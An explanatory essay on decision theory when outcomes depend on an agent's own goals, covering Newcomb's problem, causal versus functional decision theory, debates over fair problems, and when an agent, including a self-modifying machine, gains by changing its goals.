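# Decision theory when outcomes depend on the agent's own goals

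## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on an agent's goals?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person but sometimes a firm, a state or a machine. In the standard treatment, the agent's goals are taken as given and affect the world only through the options the agent picks.

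An agent's goals often affect outcomes before the agent does anything, because people try to find out what others want and treat them accordingly. An employer may hire an applicant who cares about the work over an equally able one who cares only about the salary. A government may hesitate to attack a neighbour known to be vengeful. This raises the question of whether an agent might do better, by the standard of its present goals, if it had different ones.

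### Basic terms

An *option* is something the agent can do. An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. If the agent can compare any two outcomes in a finite set, and its ranking never runs in a circle, then we can give each outcome a number so that better outcomes have higher numbers. Any such assignment is a *utility function*.

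Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4, which is the ticket's *expected utility*: the utility of each prize times its probability, added up (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). An agent's *goals* are its utility function in this richer sense, a ranking of outcomes, with strengths of preference, that its choices serve.

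The scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and what the traveller wants hasn't changed. So numbers from two different utility functions can't be compared. An agent that replaces its goals with new ones under which everything already scores a million gains nothing from the higher score. To say whether an agent gains from changing its goals, we need a fixed standard, and the natural one is the goals it had before the change.

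When several agents act, each one's result depends on what the others do. An agent's *best reply* is the option with the highest expected utility given the others' choices, and an *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which everyone is making a best reply to everyone else. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting brings a player $1,000 more whatever the other does, so it is the best reply to either choice. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which leaves each with $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would get if both cooperated.

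In their version, the players are psychological twins who reason in exactly the same way, and decision theorists disagree about what they should do. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent takes the action she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Under *causal decision theory*, she takes the action that causes the best outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) contrasts these two theories with *functional decision theory*, under which she asks which output of her decision function would give the best outcome, taking into account every place where that function is used. A twin who follows causal decision theory defects, because her choice has no effect on the other twin's. Under either of the other theories, she cooperates.

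### A model of changing one's goals

An agent starts with *original goals* U and, before anything else happens, may replace them with *adopted goals* V. Other agents then respond, and r(V) is their response when the agent's goals are V. Given that response, the agent makes the choice a(V) that is best by V. U(a(V), r(V)) is the value of that choice and response together, measured by the agent's original goals. The agent is better off, by its original goals, adopting V if this value is greater than U(a(U), r(U)), the value of keeping U.

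Now suppose that others respond in the same way, r, whatever the agent's goals are.

1. By definition a(U) is the best available choice by U when others do r, so U(a(U), r) ≥ U(x, r) for every available choice x.
2. The choice a(V) is one of those x, so U(a(U), r) ≥ U(a(V), r).

So no V is better than keeping U. Omohundro (2009) makes the same point in words in *AGI-08 Talk*, a short lecture on what self-improving machines would want: an agent that wants to maximise one utility function does best by maximising that one.

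The result also holds when others react to what the agent does, with rewards or punishments, provided that their rule for reacting does not vary with the agent's goals. If r(x) is their reaction to deed x, the same two-line argument works with U(x, r(x)) in place of U(x, r). It also works under uncertainty if U is expected utility.

Under three assumptions, a change of goals can lead to a better outcome by U only if r varies with V. First, the agent must actually find the choice that is best by its goals. A trader who keeps underrating risks might do better by her original goals if she also disliked risk, because the dislike would offset her error. Second, the agent must have the same options under either set of goals. Third, U must not depend directly on which goals the agent has.

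### Why not keep the goals and change only the behaviour?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a highly capable artificial agent would often gain by altering its goals. They also raise a puzzle about their own claim. Suppose an agent with goals U gains, as measured by U, by adopting goals V. Then the behaviour that is best by V must do better by U than the behaviour that is best by U, which is impossible. And if the behaviour that is best by V really did so well by U, the agent could simply behave that way and keep U.

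In one example of an outcome that depends on an agent's goals, a villain has a gun and a neuroscanner that shows him the agent's utility function, U. Unless the agent changes U, the villain will shoot the agent and then destroy everything to which U assigns high value.

An example with made-up numbers shows where the puzzle goes wrong. Suppose U is the number of paperclips, and the agent has enough wire to make 100 items. The villain wants the agent to adopt goals V, which are best satisfied by using the wire to make 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks.

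| Agent's goals | What it would make if spared | What the villain does | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 paperclips | shoots | 0 |
| U, but set on behaving as V-agents do | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | shoots | 0 |
| V | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | holds his fire | 60 |

The middle row is the puzzle's proposal. It fails because the villain responds to the goals the scanner shows, whatever the agent plans to do with the wire. Measured by U, changing the agent's goals from U to V yields 60 paperclips instead of none. An agent that was spared and still had goals U would make 100. That outcome, U(a(U), r(V)) in the model, is the best of all, but no agent can reach it because the villain spares only agents with goals V. The puzzle compares two ways of behaving as if the villain responded to both in the same way, and a(U) does better by U only when the response is held fixed.

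Miller and his co-authors put the answer a little differently, saying that the best behaviour in such a case includes changing U. That is right, and it removes the contradiction, since adopting V is then the best thing an agent with goals U can do. But it leaves out that the need to change U depends on what the villain inspects. If he had no scanner and instead inspected the workshop in the evening, shooting any agent that had not made 40 thumbtacks, the agent could keep U. It would survive by making 40 thumbtacks and 60 paperclips, purely out of concern for paperclips.

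In an intermediate case, the villain predicts at dawn what the agent will do with the wire, shoots or spares it on that basis, and leaves for good. If spared, an agent with goals U that reasons causally would make 100 paperclips once he had gone. The villain foresees this and shoots it. An agent with goals V survives, even though the villain cares only about thumbtacks and not about what anyone wants.

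### Four routes from goals to outcomes

An agent's goals can be correlated with outcomes in at least four ways. In the simplest, others read the agent's goals and respond to them, as the villain with the scanner does. People do this without a scanner, by inferring goals from faces, remarks and past conduct.

Outcomes can also depend on an agent's goals because others predict the behaviour those goals produce, as with the villain at dawn. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B, and may take both or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise nothing. An agent who wants money and reasons causally takes both, since the boxes are already full or empty, and can expect 0.99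 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The same agent would have taken only B, and could have expected $990,000, if before the prediction she had acquired a distaste for box A strong enough to outweigh $1,000. But the contents of B depend only on the predicted choice, whatever the agent's reason for it, so someone who wants only money and follows evidential or functional decision theory also leaves box A and can expect the same $990,000 without a change of goals.

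Goals and outcomes may also share a cause. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and gives these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% | 11% |

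(The two studies are not quite consistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% gives 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Gum protects everyone a little. Carriers die because of the gene, which also makes them tend to chew gum. Liking gum is therefore strong evidence that a person will have a fatal throat condition, yet a carrier who stopped liking it would still have the gene and would lose the protection, raising their risk of death from 89% to 99%. Other people's goals can thus be correlated with better outcomes even when adopting those goals would make an agent's own outcome worse.

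In a related case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares make the role of goals explicit by giving the agent one of two utility functions, which differ only in the value they put on smoking. The lesion determines which one she has, and she cannot tell which it is. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that it is unrealistic for an agent not to know her own desires, and that if she can feel the craving, she already has evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the case is contrived and advise philosophers to drop it. That may be right if the case is used as a puzzle about whether to smoke, but it still shows that goals can be a reliable sign of an outcome without causing it.

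Finally, an agent may have preferences about its own preferences. A former smoker may want to lose the craving even if she is certain she will never give in to it. Omohundro gives the artificial but clear example of an agent whose utility is the total time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting that function, even if nobody else notices or responds. For agents like these, the model needs V as a third term, giving U(a, r, V), because the goals are part of the outcome that U ranks. The two-line proof then no longer applies.

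An agent can appear to change its goals when it has only learned a new fact. For example, it may want X if some mathematical conjecture is true and Y if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it starts to pursue X because it has learned which part of its utility function applies. Miller and colleagues point out that the function itself has not changed.

### A test for direct dependence

One way to sort such cases is to replace the agent with one that has different goals but makes the same choices throughout, keeping everything else the same. If the outcome changes, it depends *directly* on the goals; otherwise, the goals matter only through actual or predicted behaviour, or not at all. The test is modelled on Yudkowsky's notion of a decision-determined problem, in which the only facts about the agent that affect the payoffs are the choices it makes or would make.

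The scanner case shows direct dependence. The agents in the last two rows of the villain's table would do the same with the wire, but the villain shoots only one of them. Newcomb's problem shows dependence through behaviour, because the predictor treats the woman who dislikes box A the same as a money-lover who leaves it behind on principle. In the gum case, compare a carrier who chews for pleasure with a carrier who hates gum and chews it for his health. Both face the same 89% risk. This case also shows why everything except the agent's goals must stay the same. If we replaced the agent with a passer-by who had no taste for gum, the gene would probably go too, and the outcome would change for a reason unrelated to goals. Preferences about preferences count as direct dependence, rather trivially, since the thing replaced is itself one of the things the agent cares about.

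"Throughout" has to include choices in situations that never occur. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B only if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing B full. Agents who would take both boxes find B empty because of what they would have done if it were full, even though they never see it full.

The test runs into difficulty if preferences are just patterns of choice, as in the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists. Two agents who choose alike in every possible situation would then have the same goals, so the replacement would be impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view the difficulty doesn't arise. Reading "throughout" as "throughout this problem" also avoids it, because the two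 agents can then choose differently in other situations.

The narrower reading probably excludes many cases that at first seem to fit it. The employer, for example, prefers the applicant who cares about the work. If the problem ends with the job offer, she seems to be responding to the goals themselves. But she may prefer that applicant because she expects them to take more care when nobody is checking. If the problem includes the years of employment, she is then responding to predicted behaviour. The remaining cases are those in which others care about the goals for their own sake. People want their friends to be fond of them, and would not settle for someone who only acted the part, even without fail for a lifetime. Persecutors have punished heretics who conformed in every outward respect.

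### Goals, decision procedures and intentions

An agent's goals are distinct from its decision procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as a function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. Two people facing Newcomb's problem can want money equally and still choose differently because one reasons causally and the other evidentially. Outcomes can also depend directly on the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who hates agents that follow some decision theory Q. She inspects the agent before it chooses, leaving box B empty if it is a Q-agent and filling it otherwise. The contents of box B don't depend on what the agent chooses, so everyone takes both boxes. Q-agents get $1,000 and the rest get $1,001,000. A Q-agent would need a new procedure to do better, since box B would still be empty even if its goals were entirely different.

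An agent's goals can be hard to separate from its decision procedure, because it may have goals about that procedure. Yudkowsky describes a causal theorist who values clear thinking so highly that no amount of money would make her change how she reasons. By her own utility function, she is right to refuse to become someone who takes only box B in Newcomb's problem.

An intention is a plan to do a certain thing later. An agent can form one and drop it without any change in what it wants. Yudkowsky tells of a rabbi who avoided a red light at a corner by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi held that this was legal as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. On his reading of the law, whether the drive is an offence depends on what the driver intended at that moment. Newcomb's predictor instead goes by what the agent finally does, so a resolution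 to leave box A behind earns nothing if the agent drops the resolution in front of the boxes. A resolution the agent could not drop would be a *commitment*, which is something done earlier that makes a later choice certain or more likely. It would get box B filled without changing the agent's goals. It would not help against the villain with the scanner, because an agent that is irrevocably bound to make 40 thumbtacks but still wants only paperclips is the agent in the middle row of his table.

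## Why is this case usually assumed away?

Decision theorists usually represent a choice as a table. Each row is something the agent can do, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell is the resulting outcome. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the rows are "carry" and "leave", and the columns are "rain" and "no rain". Her goals determine how good each outcome is for her, but they aren't a row or column, so the table can't represent a reward that comes from having those goals.

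The case of the villain with the neuroscanner shows what this leaves out. For an agent with goals U, who wants only paperclips, the table has a row for each way of using the wire, and every row ends in 0 paperclips. For an agent with goals V, the row for 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks ends in 60 paperclips. We need two tables to describe one situation, and nothing in either explains why they differ. We could instead draw a single table with "keep U" and "adopt V" as its rows, treating a change of goals as another act. That works if the agent can make the change before the scan. If it can't, it has to take its goals as given, like any other fact about the world.

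### Fixed tastes in economics

Economists have a version of this convention too: they take people's tastes as fixed. Milton Friedman defended it as a division of labour in which psychologists study where wants come from and economists work out what follows from them. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) went further, proposing that tastes be treated as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next.

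Stigler and Becker assume that tastes stay fixed because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has nothing more to say about it, while one who rules out that answer has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and may find one. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker assume that the listener wanted the same thing all along, musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds that skill, so the same amount of appreciation takes her less time. They treat this as a fall in its price, which leads her to consume more of it.

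Heroin has the opposite effect in their account. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the user gets less of it over time. But if the demand for euphoria falls only a little when its cost rises, the user takes more and more heroin to get it. Again, this doesn't require any change in what the user wants.

Stigler and Becker say that we must choose between the two approaches by which one gives more useful results. That is a sensible reason for a working rule in economics, and it doesn't imply that other people ignore our tastes. But taken literally, the assumption that tastes are alike rules out the cases discussed here. If every applicant for a job wanted the same things, an employer would gain nothing by finding out what any of them wanted. In the model, the response r(V) could not vary because there would be only one V.

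### Two ways to draw Newcomb's problem

Philosophers discovered the limits of payoff tables through Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind. The choice of rows is obvious, but *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) raises the question of what the columns should be. They could be her two possible predictions, or they could be "she is right" and "she is wrong".

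| | She predicted "only B" | She predicted "both" | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the two left columns, taking both boxes is $1,000 better whichever prediction she made. In the two right columns, neither row is better in both, so we have to weigh the outcomes by their probability. By this calculation, taking only B is far better if she is right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser, and it remains better as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

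Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about every number in the table but disagree about which columns to use. Causal decision theorists use the left-hand columns, because nothing the agent does now affects what the predictor predicted. They object to the right-hand columns because the agent's act does affect which of those is the actual one. If box B is already full, taking only B makes the predictor right and taking both makes her wrong. Evidential decision theorists object to the left-hand columns for a similar reason. The agent's choice is strong evidence about what the predictor predicted, and they think it is a mistake to ignore this when comparing the rows.

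### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take only box B mostly end up far richer than people who take both, so they can taunt the others with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis used this taunt in the title of a 1981 paper. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of causal decision theory, had already answered it in 1978. They argued that if a good predictor pays people whom she expects to choose irrationally, then irrational people will get rich, and their wealth doesn't show that their choice was rational.

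In 1999, James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, expanded this answer into a conversation. In his version of the problem, a rich psychologist offers people a thousand-dollar bill, having already put $1,000,000 into the bank account of everyone he expected to refuse it. Irene refuses the bill and has the million, while Rachel takes it and has only the thousand.

Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel says the psychologist knew she was the type to take the $1,000 bill, so he put nothing in her account, and by Monday the bill was the most she could get. Irene asks whether she wishes she were the type to refuse it, and Rachel admits she does. Irene thinks this settles the matter, but Rachel disagrees. She envies Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 without the bill or $1,001,000 with it, but she still thinks Irene picked the worse one.

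Rachel's answer is consistent, and it may well be a good defence of what she did on Monday. But if she had known of the psychologist's plan the Thursday before, she could have become the type who refuses instead of only wishing she were. If he is right 99% of the time, that change would have gained her $979,000 on average, the same amount that acquiring a distaste for box A before the prediction gains someone in Newcomb's problem. The change would have caused the gain, so by her own causal theory she should have been willing to pay up to that much for it.

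Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar test, which Yudkowsky had proposed earlier. A causal theorist is offered the chance to make two binding promises, one to take only box B and one not to smoke in the case where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. She will gladly make the first if the predictor has not yet made a prediction, but she will refuse the second because it would not affect the lesion.

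The two sides in Newcomb's problem agree about what an agent should do before the prediction is made and disagree only about what it should do afterward. An agent that changes its goals to influence how others respond has to do so before they respond, which is the stage where the two sides agree. It can therefore consider whether to change its goals without first deciding who is right about Newcomb's problem.

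Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, criticizes the phrase "rewards irrationality". He points out that the psychologist pays people he expects to refuse the bill, and that paying people he expected to be irrational would be a different experiment. Someone who refused the bill because she thought it was counterfeit would also get the million. Greene thinks Gibbard, Harper and Lewis probably meant only that the choice that earns the reward is irrational. He advises causal theorists to accept that rational agents end up worse off in this case and to stop blaming the psychologist.

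Yudkowsky and Soares add that saying "this problem rewards irrationality" begs the question. If we already know from other cases that a theory is bad, that description may explain why its followers happen to do well in one problem. But here the two sides disagree about whether it is irrational to take only box B.

### Payoffs for acts, for decisions and for methods

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky sorts problems by which facts about the agent affect the payoffs. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent actually does. For example, an agent might be offered $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. Agents who follow causal decision theory do as well as anyone can in such problems. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff can also depend on what the agent would choose. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined,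 because two people who both take only box B can leave with different amounts if the predictor was wrong about one of them.

Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box belongs to neither class. It pays an agent who picks the alphabetically first option only if the agent picks it because it comes first. An agent who picks it for the money gets nothing, so the payoff depends partly on how the agent arrived at the choice.

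Yudkowsky noticed that the original version of Newcomb's problem has the same feature. In a footnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick added that the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to choose at random, for example by flipping a coin. Suppose two people take only box B, one after thinking it over and the other because a coin came up heads. If the predictor foresaw how each would choose, the first finds $1,000,000 and the second finds nothing. The payoff depends on how they chose as well as what they chose, so the problem is not decision-determined. Most later versions make it decision-determined by dropping the footnote. Keeping the footnote and adding "flip a coin" to the table as a third choice would also work.

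Bell, Linsefors and colleagues take roughly the second approach in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They study machines that learn by trial and error in settings where the reward depends on the agent's *policy*, meaning the probability that it takes each action in each situation. One of their examples is a self-driving car. While other drivers know nothing about the car, driving carefully is worthwhile, since avoiding accidents presumably matters more than the lost time. Once those drivers learn that this kind of car never takes risks, they cut in front of it and refuse to give way, so its journeys get longer and driving carefully on a given day no longer brings the same benefit.

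In this version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box.

1. Taking only that box has an expected reward of 10p.
2. Taking both has an expected reward of 10p + 5, which is 5 more whatever p is.
3. The agent's overall expected reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p.

An agent with a settled policy can always gain an extra 5 on a single occasion by taking both boxes, but the best policy is never to do so. The expected payoff is 10 for an agent that never takes both boxes (p = 1), compared with 5 for one that always does (p = 0).

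Bell and colleagues then consider a common kind of learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. They prove that, if its estimates become accurate for every action, such an algorithm can settle on a policy only if each action it takes under that policy is the best one, given that it follows the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes, so the algorithm cannot settle on the policy that would earn it twice as much. This is because, like the payoff table, it assigns values to single actions and not to being a certain kind of agent.

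The model lets outcomes depend on the agent's policy, but not directly on its goals. For example, two cars might drive in exactly the same way, though one is designed to protect its passengers and the other to save its owner money on repairs. Other drivers respond only to the driving, so they treat both cars alike.

### The argument for leaving some problems out

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent always takes the option that comes first in the alphabet. Agents who follow it do badly in almost every problem, but they do best in the Alphabetical Box, where a reliable predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else.

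We can do the same for any theory T by imagining a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone except those who follow T. Followers of T do worse than everyone else, no matter how good T is. So no theory can do best in every possible problem, and doing worse because of such a mind reader is not a sign of a bad theory. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive a flu treatment. The patients on the placebo do better, but no doctor would conclude that the treatment doesn't work.

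To rank theories by how well their followers do, we have to leave some problems out. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to keep only *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. Limiting this to the problem at hand excludes cases where a mind reader pays people for what they would do in some other problem. They defend the condition by saying that agents have some control over what they do but arguably none over which decision procedure they use.

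Greene's narrower rule leaves out problems in which the conditions for reward or punishment refer essentially to the agent's decision theory. He calls the rest *theory-extensional*. Newcomb's problem, without the coin footnote, satisfies both rules, because the predictor pays anyone who can be relied on to take only box B, whatever their reason.

A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because by the time the agent chooses, nothing she does can affect what is in box B. On this view, the fair problems are roughly the action-determined ones. Causal theorists do best in these problems, just as functional decision theorists seem to do best in the wider class that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. Each side may therefore be defining fairness to suit its own theory.

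The argument from the mind reader justifies excluding problems built around a particular theory, but Newcomb's problem is not built that way. To exclude it too, causal theorists must also claim that a reward is unfair unless the agent can still cause it at the moment of choice. People who take only box B reject this claim, so it can't settle their dispute with causal theorists.

### Ranking theories and advising an agent

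In Greene's drug trial, the doctors want to know whether the treatment works, so they should disregard the deaths from poison. A patient wants to get well, so she should refuse the treatment if she knows about the poisoner. It would be absurd to tell her to ignore the trial because it was unfair.

Yudkowsky takes the same attitude to the Alphabetical Box. He doesn't count it against his theory that agents who follow it get nothing there. But he also holds that an agent who is going to face the box and can rewrite itself should become an alphabetical chooser. These two views are compatible because they concern different questions. They are also formally consistent, because once the agent can rewrite itself, "rewrite" is one of its options and gets a row in the table. Two agents who start out the same then earn different amounts because only one took that option.

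The distinction applies to goals too. Nobody would judge a decision theory by the fate of its followers if the villain shot them for liking paperclips. But an agent who knows that the villain is coming still has to decide whether to go on liking paperclips, and calling the problem unfair doesn't help it decide. Someone who wants a job, a friend or a peaceful neighbour faces the same kind of decision if she knows that the other party will try to find out what she wants. If decision theory is supposed to advise these agents, it has to cover such cases.

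The argument for exclusion also doesn't apply well to goals when the aim is to rank theories. It relies on a problem treating the followers of one theory worse than the followers of another, but the villain shoots agents with goals U and spares agents with goals V whether they reason causally, evidentially or functionally. Greene would compare theories by giving all the agents the same goals and equalizing their beliefs, abilities and luck. The scan itself then gives no theory an advantage. If the agents could all change their goals before the scan, they would do so whichever of the three theories they followed.

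The villain is therefore uninteresting, rather than unfair, to someone comparing decision theories, because he doesn't help tell them apart. This is a decent reason to leave him out of a paper about causal and functional decision theory, but it has no bearing on whether an agent's goals affect what happens to it.

### Treating goals as something to vary

Greene's own approach, which he calls *success-first* decision theory, suggests how to study goals instead. He wants decision theorists to work like experimenters, who vary one thing, hold constant whatever doesn't depend on it, and look at the result. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, we might vary the act on Monday. The deposit on Friday doesn't depend on the act, so we hold it constant, and everyone who takes the bill ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused it. Or we might vary the decision theory people follow and let the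 psychologist predict as accurately as usual. People whose theory requires refusing the bill then tend to get $1,000,000, and the others tend to get $1,000. Greene thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are really disagreeing about which of these experiments to run.

To succeed by this standard, a theory must do more than make its followers rich in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. If both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theorists take both and tend to end up poor, as causal theorists do. A good theory must also permit smoking in the lesion case, because changing a person's decision theory doesn't change whether she has the lesion, and if she abstains she only loses the pleasure of smoking.

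Greene leaves goals out of these experiments because he takes decision theory to be about means, not about what is worth wanting. That division is reasonable and resembles Friedman's. But the method also allows a third experiment, in which we keep the agent's decision theory the same, vary its adopted goals V, and measure every result by its original goals U. This is the model's comparison of U(a(V), r(V)) with U(a(U), r(U)). Since U is fixed throughout, we are not judging which ultimate aims are right. We are treating V as a means, as we would a tool or a commitment.

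Greene also notes a limit that carries over to goals. His experiment begins when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the contents of the box. Agents of one kind might still do better than agents of another, but we would be learning about whatever produced the agents, and none of them could use the result. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by adopting thumbtack-loving goals the day after the villain has scanned it and decided what to do.

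### Can anyone say exactly which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, and they illustrate the difficulty with an example. Fiona follows functional decision theory. Someone makes a copy of her and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Formally, the punishment depends only on what people do. But Fiona always does what her copy does, so she is always punished, while people who follow other theories may not be. This seems unfair to Fiona. It would be better to compare her result with that of a causal theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make this kind of adjustment in general, or whether every unfair problem has a counterpart of this sort.

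In *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem, the difficulty comes from a difference in computing power. The agent can work through all of the predictor's reasoning, but the predictor can't work through all of the agent's. The agent calculates what the predictor has done, regards the contents of box B as settled, and takes both boxes. If the predictor knows enough about such agents to expect this, she leaves B empty. A simpler agent would find the million in B if the predictor could follow its reasoning to the end and see that it would take only B.

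A two-player game shows the same thing. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is human, and the other is a machine that can simulate him perfectly and follows updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The human doesn't know the details of the theory, but he knows that the machine will predict whatever he does, so he writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, which is the most it can still get. The machine therefore gets $8 less than the human, even though it is the better predictor.

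These problems may be unfair. In both, an agent seems to lose because of how it thinks, even though the payoffs in the game depend only on the two numbers and the predictor in the first case considers only which boxes the agent will take. Repetition might remove some of the difficulty. If the predictor faces the same agent many times and learns from its record, she will come to expect whatever the agent regularly does, and the details of its reasoning will no longer matter.

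Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that a class of fair problems is worth looking for. He thinks some theory could handle the agent-simulates-predictor problem without doing worse elsewhere, so he sees no point in a definition that excludes it. Such a class may help describe the technical properties of a particular theory, but to choose between theories he would rather ask which one makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people or machines will actually face. Defenders of the search reply that it has been productive, since one class of fair problems led to causal decision theory and a wider one led to Yudkowsky's theory.

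Dai's proposal also exposes a gap in the argument for exclusion. The mind reader who punishes followers of T shows that no theory is best in *every* problem, but a theory could still be best on average when each problem is weighted by how often it comes up. Mind readers who punish followers of one decision theory hardly ever come up, so including them would make almost no difference to the average. But people treat others according to what those others seem to want every day, so by Dai's standard such cases should count for a good deal when we judge how an agent manages its goals.

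### Where rewards for goals fall

In the replacement test, we change an agent's goals but keep its choices and everything else about it the same. This separates problems that reward agents for their goals from the other problems that people call unfair.

| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Decision-determined? | Theory-extensional? | Does the payoff change if only the goals change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
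| $10 for X, nothing for Y | the act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomb's problem | the act and the prediction of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's footnote | the same, and whether the agent was expected to choose at random | No, unless choosing at random counts as a choice | Yes | No |
| Alphabetical Box | the method of choosing | No | No | No |
| Villain with the scanner | the goals | No | Yes | Yes |

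Neither the Alphabetical Box nor the villain's case is decision-determined, but for different reasons. Someone who always chooses alphabetically wins the money whether or not she wants it, so her goals make no difference. In the villain's case, the outcome depends on her goals, regardless of her method of choosing.

The villain is therefore unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because he responds to something other than behaviour, but acceptable by Greene's rule, because his reason for shooting does not refer to any decision theory. Greene's rule fits the argument for exclusion more closely, since that argument applies only to problems that single out a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude much more than the argument requires. This does not undermine their purpose, but it means that nobody has yet given a reason to think that rewarding agents for their goals is improper.

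Rewarding or punishing an agent for its goals is perhaps unfair if it can't help having them, but some agents have a say in their goals. A person can sometimes cultivate an interest or lose a craving, and a machine that can edit its own code may be able to do much more. For such agents, the rows of the table can be "keep U" and "adopt V". If they all start with goals U, the payoff in this larger problem depends only on which of the two they do, so the problem is action-determined and even a causal theorist should call it fair. An agent who started with V would be spared without doing anything. That may be unjust to the agents who started with U, but it doesn't affect which of their two options is better.

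## When does an agent gain by changing its own goals?

The villain with the scanner demands that the agent change its goals. In most cases economists have studied, nobody makes such a demand, but the agent's present goals hurt it by making others unwilling to trust it or unafraid to attack it.

### From Schelling's house buyer to Frank's blusher

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, later edition 1980). In a chapter first published as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling (1980) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, so the buyer looks for a way to make it true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, but buying it at that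 price would leave him no better off than paying $20,000 for it before the move.

The buyer does better by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and a seller who can see this may as well accept $16,000.

The bet changes what the buyer has to pay, but not what he wants. Suppose he could instead come to like the house less, so that he would pay at most $16,000 for it, and could show the seller that he had changed. His business would stay where it was, so the house would be as convenient as before and still worth $20,000 by his original goals. Buying it for $16,000 would leave him $4,000 better off by those goals. Moving the business fails because it removes the convenience that made the house valuable to him.

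Schelling comes closest to this idea in a remark about mental hospitals. He says he has only heard second-hand that inmates often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, "value systems" that make them harder to discipline with threats and better at making threats of their own. This is weak evidence about inmates, but it illustrates why someone who doesn't mind being hurt has little to fear from punishment.

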